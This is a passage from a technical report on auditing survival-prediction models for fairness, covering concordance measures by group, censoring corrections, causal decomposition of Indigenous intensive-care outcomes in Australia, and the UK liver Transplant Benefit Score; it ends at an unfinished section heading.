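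Even with no damage to the data, the two random halves differed in concordance by 0.032, so an auditor who finds a gap of that size in a small dataset may be looking at chance. Deleting half of the records raised the gap only to 0.040. The procedure also fits a separate model to each half, whereas a hospital would normally use one model for everyone, and a small group can fare quite differently under a model fitted mostly to data from a larger group. Because the halves were random, their true risks were the same, so the experiment cannot show whether these measures distinguish a bad model from a real difference in risk.

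### Pairs within and between groups

A concordance index for each group can be calculated in more than one way. *Concordance imparity*, which Zhang and Weiss introduced in *Fair Decision-making Under Uncertainty*, pairs each member of a group with everybody else, whatever their group. F(g) is the share of group g's comparable pairs that the model orders correctly, and the imparity is the largest difference between any two groups:

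C = max |F(g) − F(g′)|.

Suppose the clinic from the start of the report compares its women (Ada, Carla and Eva) with its men (Ben and Dev). The women take part in ten comparisons, counting each pair of two women twice, and the model gets eight right. The men take part in four, and the model gets two right. The imparity is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

Zhang and Weiss (2022) add a second test, for calibration, in *Longitudinal Fairness with Censorship*. The test sorts each group into ten bands by predicted survival and compares each band's average prediction with its Kaplan–Meier estimate. A model passes if no group shows a statistically significant mismatch or if the mismatches are similar across groups, so a model can count as fair even if it is poorly calibrated for every group. Passing is easier when groups are small, because significant mismatches are harder to detect.

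Imparity has a blind spot when there are only two groups. Every mixed pair then counts once for each group, so a mistake that harms a woman and favours a man lowers both fractions. The *group-conditional concordance index*, or xCI, which Wang and colleagues proposed in June 2026, keeps the two directions apart. It extends the xAUC used on the COMPAS data to censored times:

xCI(a, b) = P(Rᵢ > Rⱼ | Tᵢ < Tⱼ, i in group a, j in group b).

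Here R is the risk score and T is the time of the event, so xCI(a, b) is the chance that R orders a pair correctly when the member of group a has the event first. The clinic's seven comparable pairs divide as follows.

| Who relapsed first | Who stayed well longer | Comparable pairs | Correct | xCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | Woman | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Woman | Man | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Man | Woman | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
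| Man | Man | 0 | – | – |

The overall concordance index is the average of these values, weighted by each row's share w of the comparable pairs:

CI = Σ w(a, b) × xCI(a, b) = 3/7 × 1 + 3/7 × 1/3 + 1/7 × 1 = 5/7.

The weights depend on the patients, not the model. If members of one group rarely have the event first, the model can misorder most of the pairs in which they do and still have a good overall index. In the last row, censoring makes the clinic's only pair of men not comparable, because Ben moved away before Dev relapsed.

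The number of values grows quickly with the number of groups, reaching 16 for four groups. Wang and colleagues suggest reporting the smallest value. They advise caution in training a model to equalise the values, because the model could do so by getting worse at the pairs it handles well.

### Letting observed pairs stand in for missing ones

Censoring can also create a gap in concordance between groups for which a model works equally well. In both Groups A and B, for example, a model might correctly order 90% of pairs in which the earlier stroke happens in the first year, but only 60% of those in which it happens in the second. This example excludes pairs in which both strokes happen in the same year.

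| | Pairs settled in year one | Pairs settled in year two | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20 × 80 = 1,600 | 20 × 60 = 1,200 | 77% |
| Group B, as observed | 20 × 80 = 1,600 | 10 × 30 = 300 | 85% |
| Group B, weighted | 1,600 | 300 × 4 = 1,200 | 77% |

The model looks eight points better for Group B only because many of the difficult pairs have disappeared. *Inverse probability weighting* restores them. Anyone in Group B has a one-in-two chance of still being under observation in the second year, and a pair is visible only if both members are, which has a chance of one in four. Each visible pair therefore counts four times. In general, if K_a(t) is the probability that a member of group a is still under observation at time t, the weight is

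1 / (K_a(t) × K_b(t)).

The analyst estimates K with the Kaplan–Meier method, treating leaving the study as the event. Wang and colleagues prove that the weighted index approaches the true one as the sample grows, provided that within each group, leaving is unrelated to both the time of the event and the risk score. This condition is hard to meet because it fails whenever sicker patients are more likely to drop out. The weights also become unstable late in a study. If only 1% of each group remains, each observed pair gets a weight of 10,000, so the analyst has to stop the comparison before then.

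### Who is ranked wrongly for stroke

Wang and colleagues applied the index to ten-year stroke risk among Black and white participants in three long-running American studies. They compared a Cox model, a random survival forest and an *accelerated failure time* model, in which a person's characteristics lengthen or shorten the time to the event.

| Model | Both Black | Both white | Black patient has the earlier stroke | White patient has the earlier stroke |
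|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Random survival forest | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Accelerated failure time | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.57 |

The Cox model ranks white patients against each other slightly better than it ranks Black patients against each other. In pairs of one Black and one white patient, it gives the higher score to the patient who has the earlier stroke 83% of the time if that patient is Black and 62% of the time if that patient is white. If a clinic had one preventive appointment for each mixed pair and gave it to the patient with the higher score, the patient with the earlier stroke would miss out in 38% of the pairs where that patient is white and 17% of those where that patient is Black.

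Comparisons within groups give the opposite result. *Predictive Accuracy of Stroke Risk Prediction Models Across Black and White Race* (Hong, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) used data on 62,482 people from the same three studies and a fourth. Existing risk equations had a concordance of 0.76 for white women and 0.69 for Black women, and of about 0.71 for white men and 0.65 for Black men. New machine learning models did not do significantly better, and the researchers concluded that the equations need more risk factors.

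Both findings can hold at once, because a model may be poor at telling which Black patients are in most danger and still give Black patients as a group higher scores. As with COMPAS, adding a constant to every Black patient's score would leave the figure within the group unchanged but raise the 0.83 and lower the 0.62.

### Heart disease, men and women

PREVENT is a set of equations from the American Heart Association that predicts heart disease and stroke. It has separate versions for men and women and does not use race. Wang and colleagues tested it on about 20,000 patients in a large collection of American health records.

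| Predicted event | Both men | Both women | Man first, woman later | Woman first, man later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cardiovascular disease | 0.745 | 0.825 | 0.815 | 0.755 |
| Disease from clogged arteries | 0.698 | 0.801 | 0.792 | 0.700 |
| Heart failure | 0.823 | 0.861 | 0.862 | 0.823 |

PREVENT ranks women by risk more accurately than it ranks men. In pairs of one woman and one man, it is more accurate when the man has the event first. Wang and colleagues see no substantial disparity, partly because the gap in these mixed pairs is smaller than the gap between women-only and men-only pairs.

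That comparison offers little reassurance, because the two gaps have the same source. In every row, accuracy depends almost entirely on the sex of the person who stays well longer. For disease from clogged arteries, it is about 0.80 when that person is a woman and 0.70 when he is a man, regardless of the sex of the person who has the event first. This pattern suggests that men and women who fall ill have similar scores, while men who stay well have higher scores than women who stay well. A woman in danger is therefore ranked against many healthy men with high scores.

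Kallus and Zhou found a milder version in data from the Framingham heart study, where the yes-or-no outcome was whether a patient developed heart disease within ten years. Their model's AUC was 0.768 for both sexes. But in pairs of one man and one woman, only one of whom developed heart disease, the model ranked that patient higher 80% of the time if it was the man and 74% if it was the woman. Adjusting one sex's scores nearly removed the difference without lowering the overall AUC, whereas the same kind of adjustment on the COMPAS data lowered it slightly.

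### The same patients as times and as yes-or-no outcomes

The PREVENT results by race and insurance are harder to interpret. In *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026) propose a single value for each group, based on every comparable pair that includes at least one member of that group. They calculated it for the larger set of 554,675 patients, once with event times and once with a yes-or-no outcome.

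| Group | Within group, times | Within group, yes-or-no | All pairs with the group, times | All pairs with the group, yes-or-no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.769 | 0.785 | 0.840 | 0.710 |
| Black | 0.777 | 0.772 | 0.765 | 0.790 |
| White | 0.776 | 0.773 | 0.767 | 0.789 |
| Hispanic | 0.779 | 0.781 | 0.841 | 0.710 |
| Publicly insured | 0.683 | 0.676 | 0.630 | 0.825 |

An analysis of times to an event suggests that PREVENT works best for Asian and Hispanic patients and worst for publicly insured patients, but treating the same data as yes-or-no outcomes suggests the reverse.

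The yes-or-no version appears to count everyone without a recorded event as healthy, including people who left after a few years. That could shift the results somewhat, but hardly this much, since the values within groups barely change. The separate xCI values in the study by Wang, Tian and colleagues may help explain the difference. Between white and Asian patients they are 0.849 and 0.679, presumably with the white patient having the earlier event in the first figure. The value for Asian patients is 0.840 in the version that uses times, close to the higher of these, and 0.710 in the yes-or-no version, close to the lower. The match is similar for publicly insured patients, whose xCI values against privately insured patients are 0.578 and 0.859.

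The calculation for times seems to reflect mostly pairs in which the group's member stayed well, and the yes-or-no calculation mostly pairs in which that member fell ill. By definition, each should include both kinds of pair. One of the calculations may contain an error, so neither ranking of the groups is safe to act on. The xCI values are easier to interpret because they keep the two directions separate.

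### Leaving sex out of the model

Wang and colleagues also used the FLC data on deaths among older residents of a US county to test whether removing the protected attribute helps. They then made sex easier to infer by raising every woman's level of one blood protein by one unit and lowering her level of another by one unit, and fitted the models again.

| Model | Both men | Both women | Man dies first | Woman dies first | Gap in mixed pairs |
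|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With sex | 0.598 | 0.668 | 0.805 | 0.426 | 0.378 |
| Without sex | 0.601 | 0.669 | 0.641 | 0.628 | 0.013 |
| With sex, altered data | 0.598 | 0.668 | 0.805 | 0.426 | 0.378 |
| Without sex, altered data | 0.596 | 0.666 | 0.775 | 0.465 | 0.310 |

The model that included sex did worse than guessing on pairs of a man and a woman in which the woman died first. Removing sex nearly eliminated the gap. In the altered data, removing sex closed less than a fifth of the gap, because the model could now infer sex from the blood proteins. Wang and colleagues write that the model without sex then had the largest gap of all, but in their figures its gap is smaller than the ordinary model's. The alteration did not affect a model that could use sex, since it could correct for the shift in the proteins.

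These models were weak. Cox models in other experiments on the same data ordered about 80% of pairs correctly, so the Cox model here may have lacked an important predictor such as age. The alteration was also artificial, so it does not show how much can be learned about a patient's sex from real blood tests.

### Unfair ranking or different risk

As with the xAUC, the two directions can differ even if every score is correct. Suppose everyone has either a high or a low risk of stroke, and the high-risk hazard is three times the low-risk one. In a pair with one high-risk and one low-risk person, the high-risk person then has the earlier stroke three times in four. Half of Group C and a quarter of Group D are at high risk. The table shows 32 typical mixed pairs, each with one person from each group, and counts a tie in the scores as half right.

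| Pair | Number | C has the earlier stroke | D has the earlier stroke |
|---|---|---|---|
| C high, D low | 12 | 9 (all right) | 3 (all wrong) |
| C low, D high | 4 | 1 (wrong) | 3 (all right) |
| Same risk | 16 | 8 (half right) | 8 (half right) |
| Share right | | 13 of 18, or 72% | 7 of 14, or 50% |

The gap is 22 points, about the same as the 21 points for the Cox model of stroke, although no better prediction is possible from the available information.

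Black Americans have strokes more often than white Americans. Michael Pencina, a co-author of the study of 62,482 people, told the medical news site Healio (2023) that incidence is "much higher" in Black than in white adults. By a rough calculation, a stroke rate one and a half times as high in Black participants as in white participants would explain the whole gap, giving about the four values for the Cox model. This assumes that scores follow bell curves with equal spread and that a given score means the same risk in both groups. A difference in risk of that size is plausible, so the gap alone is weak evidence of a faulty model.

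Calibration offers a better test. If the model exaggerated Black patients' risk, bringing the groups' scores closer together would improve both calibration and the order of mixed pairs. *Exploring trade-offs in equitable stroke risk prediction* (Engelhard, Wojdyla and colleagues, 2025) tried this with the same three studies, using a constraint that made predictions more similar between the groups. The constraint improved the ranking of mixed pairs but worsened calibration within each group, and models without race fell in between. We would expect this result if much of the gap reflects a real difference in stroke rates.

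The FLC model fails the same kind of test. Similar shares of women and men died during that study, so a difference in death rates cannot easily explain a gap of 38 points. Here the gap was a defect of the model, and it could be repaired by removing sex, with no loss of accuracy. If the four kinds of pair were equally common, overall concordance would rise from 62% to 63%.

A model can pass a calibration test and still not be good enough. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) notes that the best possible predictor is always calibrated, but worse predictors can be calibrated too.

 

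A model that used only each patient's race, and gave everyone their group's average risk, would be perfectly calibrated. It would also rank every Black patient above every white patient, so its two values for mixed pairs would be 1 and 0. A calibrated score cannot rank patients worse than chance overall, so Wang and colleagues go too far when they write that calibration is possible even if the order is totally incorrect. But the errors in mixed pairs can all rank the same group too high. Better risk factors, which Hong and colleagues called for, would shrink the gap without making anyone's prediction less accurate, since a perfect predictor orders every pair correctly.

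Researchers have not agreed on how large a gap must be to count as unfair. Wang and colleagues call the 21-point gap for stroke a notable disparity. In the study of 554,675 patients, a team with some of the same members found gaps of 17 points between white and Asian patients, 28 between privately and publicly insured patients, and 29 between people with and without a college education. That team still judged PREVENT fair, citing its mostly consistent calibration.

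Wang and colleagues consider the order of patients most relevant when they compete for a scarce resource, as on a waiting list, and less relevant when a cheap preventive service is open to everyone eligible. Prescribing a statin to one patient does not stop another from getting one, so a white patient whose predicted risk is correct loses nothing when a Black patient ranks higher. If the clinic had only one place to give, the white patient could lose it.

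## Intensive care in Australia: explaining survival gaps over time

When two groups really differ in risk, the measures used so far can't explain why. In *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis*, the statistician Drago Plečko argues that even unlimited data would not help, because different causes can produce the same statistical gap. The study compares deaths after intensive care among Indigenous Australians (Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people) with those among other patients. It examines these outcomes rather than auditing a prediction model, though somebody might later use them to train one.

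### Three routes to the same outcome

Plečko starts from a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Write A for Indigenous status and T for the time of death. The diagram has two more sets of variables. Z contains age, sex and the socioeconomic status of the patient's postcode. W describes the patient's condition on admission: the diagnosis, a standard estimate of the risk of death, and whether the admission was planned. Indigenous status can then be linked to survival in three ways:

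- *Direct effect* (A → T): survival differs between patients with the same recorded age, background and illness.
- *Indirect effect* (A → W → T): Indigenous patients arrive with different illnesses, for example because they had less access to preventive care.
- *Spurious effect* (A ↔ Z → T): the groups differ in age and other background factors that affect survival. The double arrow means that these factors share historical causes with Indigenous status, but neither causes the other.

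The gap at time t is the share of non-Indigenous patients who survive past t minus the share of Indigenous patients who do. A positive gap means that Indigenous patients have lower survival.

To split the gap, Plečko calculates average survival for imaginary mixtures of the two groups. Let M(a, b, c) be the average when patients have the background of group c, the illnesses that group b has at each age and background, and the survival that group a has with each illness:

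M(a, b, c) = Σ P(T > t | a, z, w) × P(w | b, z) × P(z | c), summed over all z and w.

If N stands for non-Indigenous and I for Indigenous, the gap is M(N, N, N) − M(I, I, I). The analysis moves between the two terms by changing one letter at a time.

In an invented example, 96% of young, mildly ill non-Indigenous patients survive six months. Being old lowers survival by 5 percentage points, and being severely ill lowers it by 10. An Indigenous patient's chance of survival is 1 point higher than that of a non-Indigenous patient of the same age and severity of illness. Of the Indigenous patients, 20% are old and 60% are severely ill, compared with 60% and 30% of the non-Indigenous patients.

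| Average | Survival | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| M(I, I, I), Indigenous patients | 90% | |
| M(N, I, I) | 89% | −1 (direct) |
| M(N, N, I) | 92% | +3 (indirect) |
| M(N, N, N), non-Indigenous patients | 90% | −2 (spurious) |

The total gap is zero, although illness costs Indigenous patients three points of survival.

### Estimating the effects at each time

The first step is to estimate each patient's survival curve from A, Z and W, for example with a random survival forest. Some patients were still alive when the registry extracted its data, so their survival times are censored, but the extraction date is unrelated to their health. Plečko also derives a method that uses the observed outcomes to correct the estimated curves. This protects against errors in the survival model if the models of censoring and group membership are right.

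In the second step, the curves are known, so each patient's chance of surviving past day 50 is a number that depends only on A, Z and W. Plečko proves that this number can replace T in the diagram. The analyst can then split the day-50 gap with existing methods for fixed outcomes, and repeat the calculation for every other day. The same approach works for average survival time up to a limit. For hazards, the three effects multiply instead of adding.

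### Opposing effects after intensive care

The data come from a registry that covers 98% of Australia's intensive care units. Plečko used the records of 249,958 patients, 10,436 of them Indigenous, who were admitted to 181 hospitals between January 2023 and July 2024.

Indigenous patients' survival disadvantage grew for the first three weeks. It then shrank, and after day 80 the confidence interval included zero. By day 180 the estimate slightly favoured Indigenous patients. An auditor who treated survival as a yes-or-no outcome would therefore find a disadvantage if they measured it at three weeks, but none at six months.

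The three effects changed differently over time. The effect through illness at admission lowered Indigenous patients' survival by almost three percentage points after 50 days and kept growing until day 180. The spurious effect also grew, but in their favour, probably because they were younger. The direct effect favoured them too, but levelled off after about day 50.

Three percentage points is a large difference in this setting. *Twelve‐month mortality outcomes for Indigenous and non‐Indigenous people* (Secombe, Brown and colleagues, 2022) found that 10.6% of patients in the same registry died within 90 days of admission in 2017–2019. The study also shows that a simple comparison by age can reveal a lot without a causal diagram. Overall, the hazard of death was almost the same for Indigenous and non-Indigenous patients (a ratio of 1.01). But it was 1.51 times as high for Indigenous patients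 among people aged 50 or under, and 1.21 times as high among older people. The overall ratio hid these differences because the median Indigenous patient was 15 years younger.

A gap in a yes-or-no outcome can also be split into the three effects. *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (Plečko, Secombe and colleagues, 2025) does this for hospital deaths among 1,035,890 Australian patients. Indigenous patients had 4 more deaths per 1,000 than other patients. Illness accounted for 27 more, while background factors accounted for 18 fewer and the direct effect for 5 fewer. In a Boston hospital, Black patients were less likely to die than white patients, but each of the three effects had the same sign as in Australia.

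Classification was therefore enough to find the opposing effects. The survival analysis also shows their timing, in particular that the disadvantage through illness keeps growing for months, although the median patient leaves hospital after about a week. The exact shares in both analyses need some caution because Plečko and colleagues found that the effects interact in the Australian data, so changing the letters in a different order could give different figures.

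### When death prevents readmission

Plečko also studied how soon patients return to intensive care. Here death is a competing event, because a patient who dies can never return.

Suppose two groups of 100 patients leave intensive care. In the first group, 40 die in the first month, and 15 of the remaining 60 return in the second month. In the second group, nobody dies, and 25 return in the second month. The share of the original 100 who return, called the *cumulative incidence*, is 15% in the first group and 25% in the second. A hospital needs these figures to plan its beds, but they make the first group look better off because so many of its patients died.

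If the analyst instead treats the deaths as ordinary censoring, the Kaplan–Meier estimate is 25% for both groups. As a forecast of actual readmissions, this is 10 percentage points too high for the first group and correct for the second. *Competing Risks* proves that this error differs between groups when their risks of the competing event differ, and that a more flexible model does not remove it.

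The Kaplan–Meier estimate is instead meant to show how many patients would return if nobody died. *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (2018) describes this as the risk under a hypothetical intervention that eliminates the competing event. Plečko asks this question about readmission. The estimate of 25% for the first group is probably too low, because frail patients are more likely both to die and to need intensive care again, which makes the deaths informative censoring.

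To allow for this, Plečko links the two times with a copula, which combines the separate chances of avoiding each event into the chance of avoiding both. Its strength is given by *Kendall's τ*, which is 0 if the times are unrelated and 1 if the patient who would die sooner would always be readmitted sooner too. One common copula of the type that Plečko uses, the Clayton copula, is

P(neither event by t) = (S^−θ + G^−θ − 1)^(−1/θ), where θ = 2τ / (1 − τ).

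S is the chance of avoiding readmission if nobody died, and G is the chance of avoiding death. After two months, 45% of the first group have neither died nor been readmitted. G is 60%, because all the deaths came before the first readmission. With τ at 0.5, θ is 2, and solving for S gives 56%, so 44% would have been readmitted if nobody had died.

| Assumed τ | First group, would return | Second group, would return |
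|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 27% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 54% | 25% |

The groups look equal at τ = 0, but at 0.8 the first group's readmission rate is more than twice the second's. The problem is smaller in the Australian data, because far fewer patients die so soon and τ therefore matters less. In real data, deaths and readmissions also occur within the same short intervals. Each τ then gives only upper and lower limits for S, and Plečko uses the midpoint. The limits converge as the intervals get shorter.

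Plečko tried τ at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. Indigenous patients had a higher estimated burden of readmission overall, and the gap grew over time. Illness at admission raised their burden and their lower age reduced it, as with deaths. The direct effect appeared to increase readmissions, although for deaths it had favoured Indigenous patients. However, the confidence intervals were too wide for firm conclusions about the size of the total gap or the direct effect. Plečko acknowledges that the choice of copula is itself an assumption. The analysis appears to use the same τ for both groups, so it would miss the effects of a stronger link in one of them.

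### What the direct effect may contain

Plečko and colleagues suggest that the direct effect in favour of Indigenous patients may come from poor access to GPs rather than better hospital treatment. If poor access lets preventable conditions get worse, more people with milder illnesses end up in intensive care, and these people usually survive. Compared with other Australians, Indigenous people were 2.8 times as likely to enter intensive care for a medical reason and 14% less likely to enter it after planned surgery.

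For example, suppose 10 of 100 intensive care patients die. Of the 100, 40 have preventable conditions, and one of those 40 dies. If earlier treatment kept all 40 healthy, 9 of the remaining 60 patients would die. The death rate in intensive care would rise from 10% to 15% even though one more person survived.

The evidence for this explanation is moderate. Across 12 combinations of age and type of admission, the direct effect tended to be more favourable where Indigenous people had a higher relative risk of admission, with a correlation of 0.45. Different rates of disease could also contribute to this pattern.

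Remoteness may contribute too. In Secombe and colleagues' data, 52% of Indigenous patients lived in outer regional or remote areas, compared with 14% of others. If the sickest people in remote areas die before they reach intensive care, those who arrive will survive unusually often. *The association between remoteness of injury and in-hospital mortality* (Read, Hayes and Sullivan, 2025) found signs of this among people badly injured in car crashes and treated at a Melbourne hospital. Those injured in the most remote areas had about 30% lower odds of dying in hospital than the rest, though this difference could have been due to chance. After the researchers allowed for deaths before arrival, the odds for people injured in the most remote areas were about 60% higher than for the rest.

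Plečko names remoteness as a possible unmeasured influence on illness and survival, and leaving it out could affect the results a great deal. When Secombe and colleagues adjusted for remoteness along with age, illness, hospital type, state and socioeconomic status, Indigenous patients had a 20% higher hazard of death over twelve months, which is opposite in direction to Plečko's direct effect. Remoteness may not be the reason, because the studies also differ in their years, length of follow-up and statistical methods. But Secombe and colleagues calculated remoteness from postcodes, which Plečko already used for socioeconomic status, so it should be possible to check whether it explains the difference.

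The result also depends on how the groups are defined. Secombe and colleagues repeated their analysis, counting people as Indigenous if either the registry or the national death index recorded them that way. This added 353 people to the Indigenous group and raised the excess hazard from 20% to 45%. But the death index contains only people who have died, so it could not add any survivors to the group. The larger figure is therefore biased upwards, much as the extra reoffenders in ProPublica's data inflated the rate of reoffending.

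These problems make it hard to interpret the direct effect as the result of being Indigenous. The direct effect is the difference that remains after accounting for the recorded variables. If the registry recorded frailty in more detail, for instance, part of the direct effect might become indirect.

### Whether illness is a fair explanation

The decomposition doesn't determine which effects are unfair. A hospital could reasonably argue that it isn't responsible for how ill its patients are when they arrive, so an audit of its care should exclude the indirect effect. A health ministry can't make that argument if the illness results from poor access to care, and the indirect effect may then be the main injustice it has to address.

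The spurious effect favours Indigenous patients because they are younger, but needing intensive care at 51 instead of 67 is not an advantage. Plečko and colleagues attribute the lower age mainly to chronic illness and poor access to care. If they are right, age at admission is partly a result of the disadvantages that come with Indigenous status, whereas the diagram treats age as a background factor that Indigenous status does not cause.

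Pham, Chen and colleagues (2025) address the same question in *The Boundaries of Fair AI in Medical Image Prognosis*, for models that predict the time to death, Alzheimer's disease or severe eye disease from medical images. They use a causal diagram to identify five things that can differ between groups: the images, the times to the event, the censoring rates, how closely the images are related to the times, and how closely they are related to censoring. They then measure fairness by the gap in predictive accuracy, whatever its cause.

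The researchers trained over 20,000 models and found accuracy gaps between groups on all three datasets. The gaps tended to be larger where the data differed more. On the eye data, the concordance gap between white and non-white patients was 11 points, and the best fairness method reduced it to about 7. But across all the settings, no fairness method produced significantly smaller gaps than the ordinary model. When the researchers deliberately damaged one group's training data, accuracy sometimes fell more for the other group, so the gap narrowed while predictions got worse for both.

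Pham and colleagues assume that there is only one possible event and that censoring is uninformative. The second assumption is doubtful for deaths in hospital if observation ends when patients are well enough to go home. They also acknowledge that equalising accuracy can remove medically useful information, and recommend that researchers work with doctors to separate fair causes from unfair ones. Their examples show how difficult this is. They consider the pathway valid when women are censored more often because they get less follow-up for heart conditions, but invalid when censoring differs by race because of unequal access to care. In both cases, patients leave the data early because they received less care.

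## Liver transplants: ranking patients by predicted survival

A donated liver usually goes to one patient, and the United Kingdom and the United States both use predictions of survival to decide who is offered it first. The British score compares a patient's expected survival with and without the transplant. The American score predicts only how likely the patient is to die soon without a transplant. Critics say the British score disadvantages the young, and older versions of the American score disadvantaged women.

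### The Transplant Benefit Score

Before 2018, UK transplant centres received livers from their own regions and chose patients mainly by need, according to Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. In 2013 NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, asked a working group to find a system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins it. The group considered three goals, which the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes as follows:

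- *Need*: the sickest patients go first.
- *Utility*: the patients who would live longest after a transplant go first.
- *Benefit*: the patients whose lives the transplant would extend the most go first.

The group chose benefit. Let S₁(t) be a patient's predicted chance of surviving past time t with the liver on offer, and S₀(t) the chance without a transplant. The *Transplant Benefit Score* is then

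∫₀⁵ S₁(t) dt − ∫₀⁵ S₀(t) dt,

with t in years. Each integral is the average time that such a patient would live within the next five years, so nobody can get more than five years from either one. The British Liver Trust describes the score more simply, as a difference in the chance of being alive after five years.

NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) lists six donor characteristics and 16 patient characteristics used in the calculation, the latter including age, blood test results and the size of any tumours. A computer recalculates the scores for every liver, and the highest-scoring patient of a suitable weight and blood group gets the first offer.

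According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, 2,389 of 6,623 transplants used livers allocated by the score. The most urgent patients are offered livers first, and doctors at local centres allocate livers from donors whose hearts had stopped. A tenth of the remaining livers, chosen at random, go to a separate list, ranked by waiting time, for people whose illness is disabling but less likely to kill them soon.

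Predicting survival without a transplant is difficult because patients leave the waiting list when they get a liver, so how long they would have survived without one is never observed. If doctors give livers to the sickest patients first, this censoring is informative. A model that ignored this would give too much weight to patients who were well enough to wait, and would overestimate how long very sick patients survive without a transplant.

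### What the five-year limit leaves out

Suppose a 25-year-old would live another 10 years on average without a transplant and 40 with one, while a 62-year-old would live another 2 years without a transplant and 15 with one. If each patient's hazard of death stays constant, a patient with a life expectancy of L years lives an average of L × (1 − exp(−5/L)) years within the five-year limit.

| | 25-year-old | 62-year-old |
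|---|---|---|
| Lifetime gain from a transplant | 30 years | 13 years |
| Time alive in the next five years, with a transplant | 56 months | 51 months |
| Time alive in the next five years, without one | 47 months | 22 months |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 9 months | 29 months |

The older patient gets the liver, although the younger one would gain more than twice as many years. The score counts 19% of the older patient's gain and less than 3% of the younger one's.

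A slightly longer limit would not help much, since the younger patient in this example comes first only if the limit is longer than about 28 years. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* used a longer limit than the British score and still found a smaller gain for patients aged 18 to 29 (4.9 years) than for those aged 50 to 69 (6.3 years). Without a transplant, young patients lived longer than older ones, and the limit presumably cut off many of the years that a transplant would have given the younger patients.

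A patient group had warned of this in 2015, three years before the scheme began. *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* (Narayanan, Wang and colleagues) quotes the group's objection that the five-year limit "diminishes the benefits for younger patients". The developers chose five years because data on longer survival were not readily available. The limit also defeats part of the score's purpose, because most groups of patients live about 4.5 of the first five years after a transplant. The first integral therefore hardly varies, and the score mainly measures need.

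The ranking can be defended on the grounds that the 25-year-old can wait for another liver and the 62-year-old probably cannot, but only if younger patients move up the list as they get sicker. There is evidence that many do not. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by patient charities, quotes a 2024 modelling study by Attia and co-authors in which some older patients who were not ill enough to join the waiting list had a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients with severe disease. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority, however ill they were.

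The five-year limit alone cannot produce that result. If the 25-year-old became so ill that she would live only two years without a transplant, her score would rise to 34 months and she would overtake the older patient. She stays behind only if the model also gives her age enough weight to predict that she will survive without a transplant despite severe illness.

Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues (2026), in *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation*, found that among the sickest American patients, as measured by severity score, 87.5% of those aged 18 to 35 survived 180 days on the waiting list, compared with 65% of those aged 65 and over. This suggests that a model that ignored age would underestimate the danger to older patients, though it doesn't show that the British model gives age the right weight.

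The 2024 study also reports that after the scheme began, livers shifted from younger to older patients and death rates became equal across ages. Someone who wants equal death rates could therefore see the shift as a correction, while someone who counts lost years of life would see it as a new injustice.

### A prediction that cancer lengthens life

The dispute over liver cancer began with an error in the score's predictions, which Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) criticised in a letter to *The Lancet*, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. Narayanan and colleagues explain that the algorithm predicted that a patient with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it. Patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score in its first three years.

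NHS Blood and Transplant had fitted separate models to patients with and without cancer. The cancer patients in the records may have been healthier in other ways, for instance because their livers still worked fairly well. Each model could then be accurate for typical patients in its own group and still give an absurd answer when researchers changed only a patient's diagnosis. Inspecting the weights of either model would not reveal the problem, because it appears only when researchers run the same patient's data through both.

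Raj and co-authors defended the score in a reply in *The Lancet*. According to a reader's comment on the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, they argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do poorly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. They also pointed to lower mortality on the waiting list. The American study *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* supports part of this defence. It concludes that patients with the most common type of liver cancer gain from a transplant, but that patients without it are likely to gain more because their livers work less well. A score without the error might therefore still rank many cancer patients low.

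NHS Blood and Transplant's advisers had agreed in November 2019 to review cancer patients' access to transplants. The revised models took effect in October 2022. In May 2023 NHS Blood and Transplant also removed the effect of being in hospital from the models for patients without cancer, but it kept the five-year limit.

### Results and the official review

Simulations before the launch predicted fewer deaths on the waiting list and more years of life across the population, according to *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*. The results have been less clear. In the years before the scheme, 10% to 11% of adult patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the annual figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. One-year survival after a transplant has not changed significantly.

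The pandemic complicates this comparison, as does the move from regional to national lists, which happened at the same time as the switch to the new score. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that any lives saved came from the national list or from better predictions of need. Neither explanation depends on the score's predictions of survival after a transplant.

An official review in 2025 recommended replacing the benefit score. PSC Support, a charity for people with a chronic bile duct disease, lists the main proposals in *NLOS*, its response to a draft of the review. The new score would rank patients by need and take account of quality of life. It would not use age "as an unadjusted variable", and patients could appeal against their priority. Patients with some diagnoses would get extra points. PSC Support backed these changes, but complained that adjustments agreed more than five years earlier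 had still not been made.

In November 2025, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) reported that the organisation's statisticians were examining the effects of the recommendations. A month later, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, who had co-written the letter about cancer patients, would help lead its implementation. The Transplant Benefit Score was still in use at the start of 2026.

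### MELD and women's kidneys

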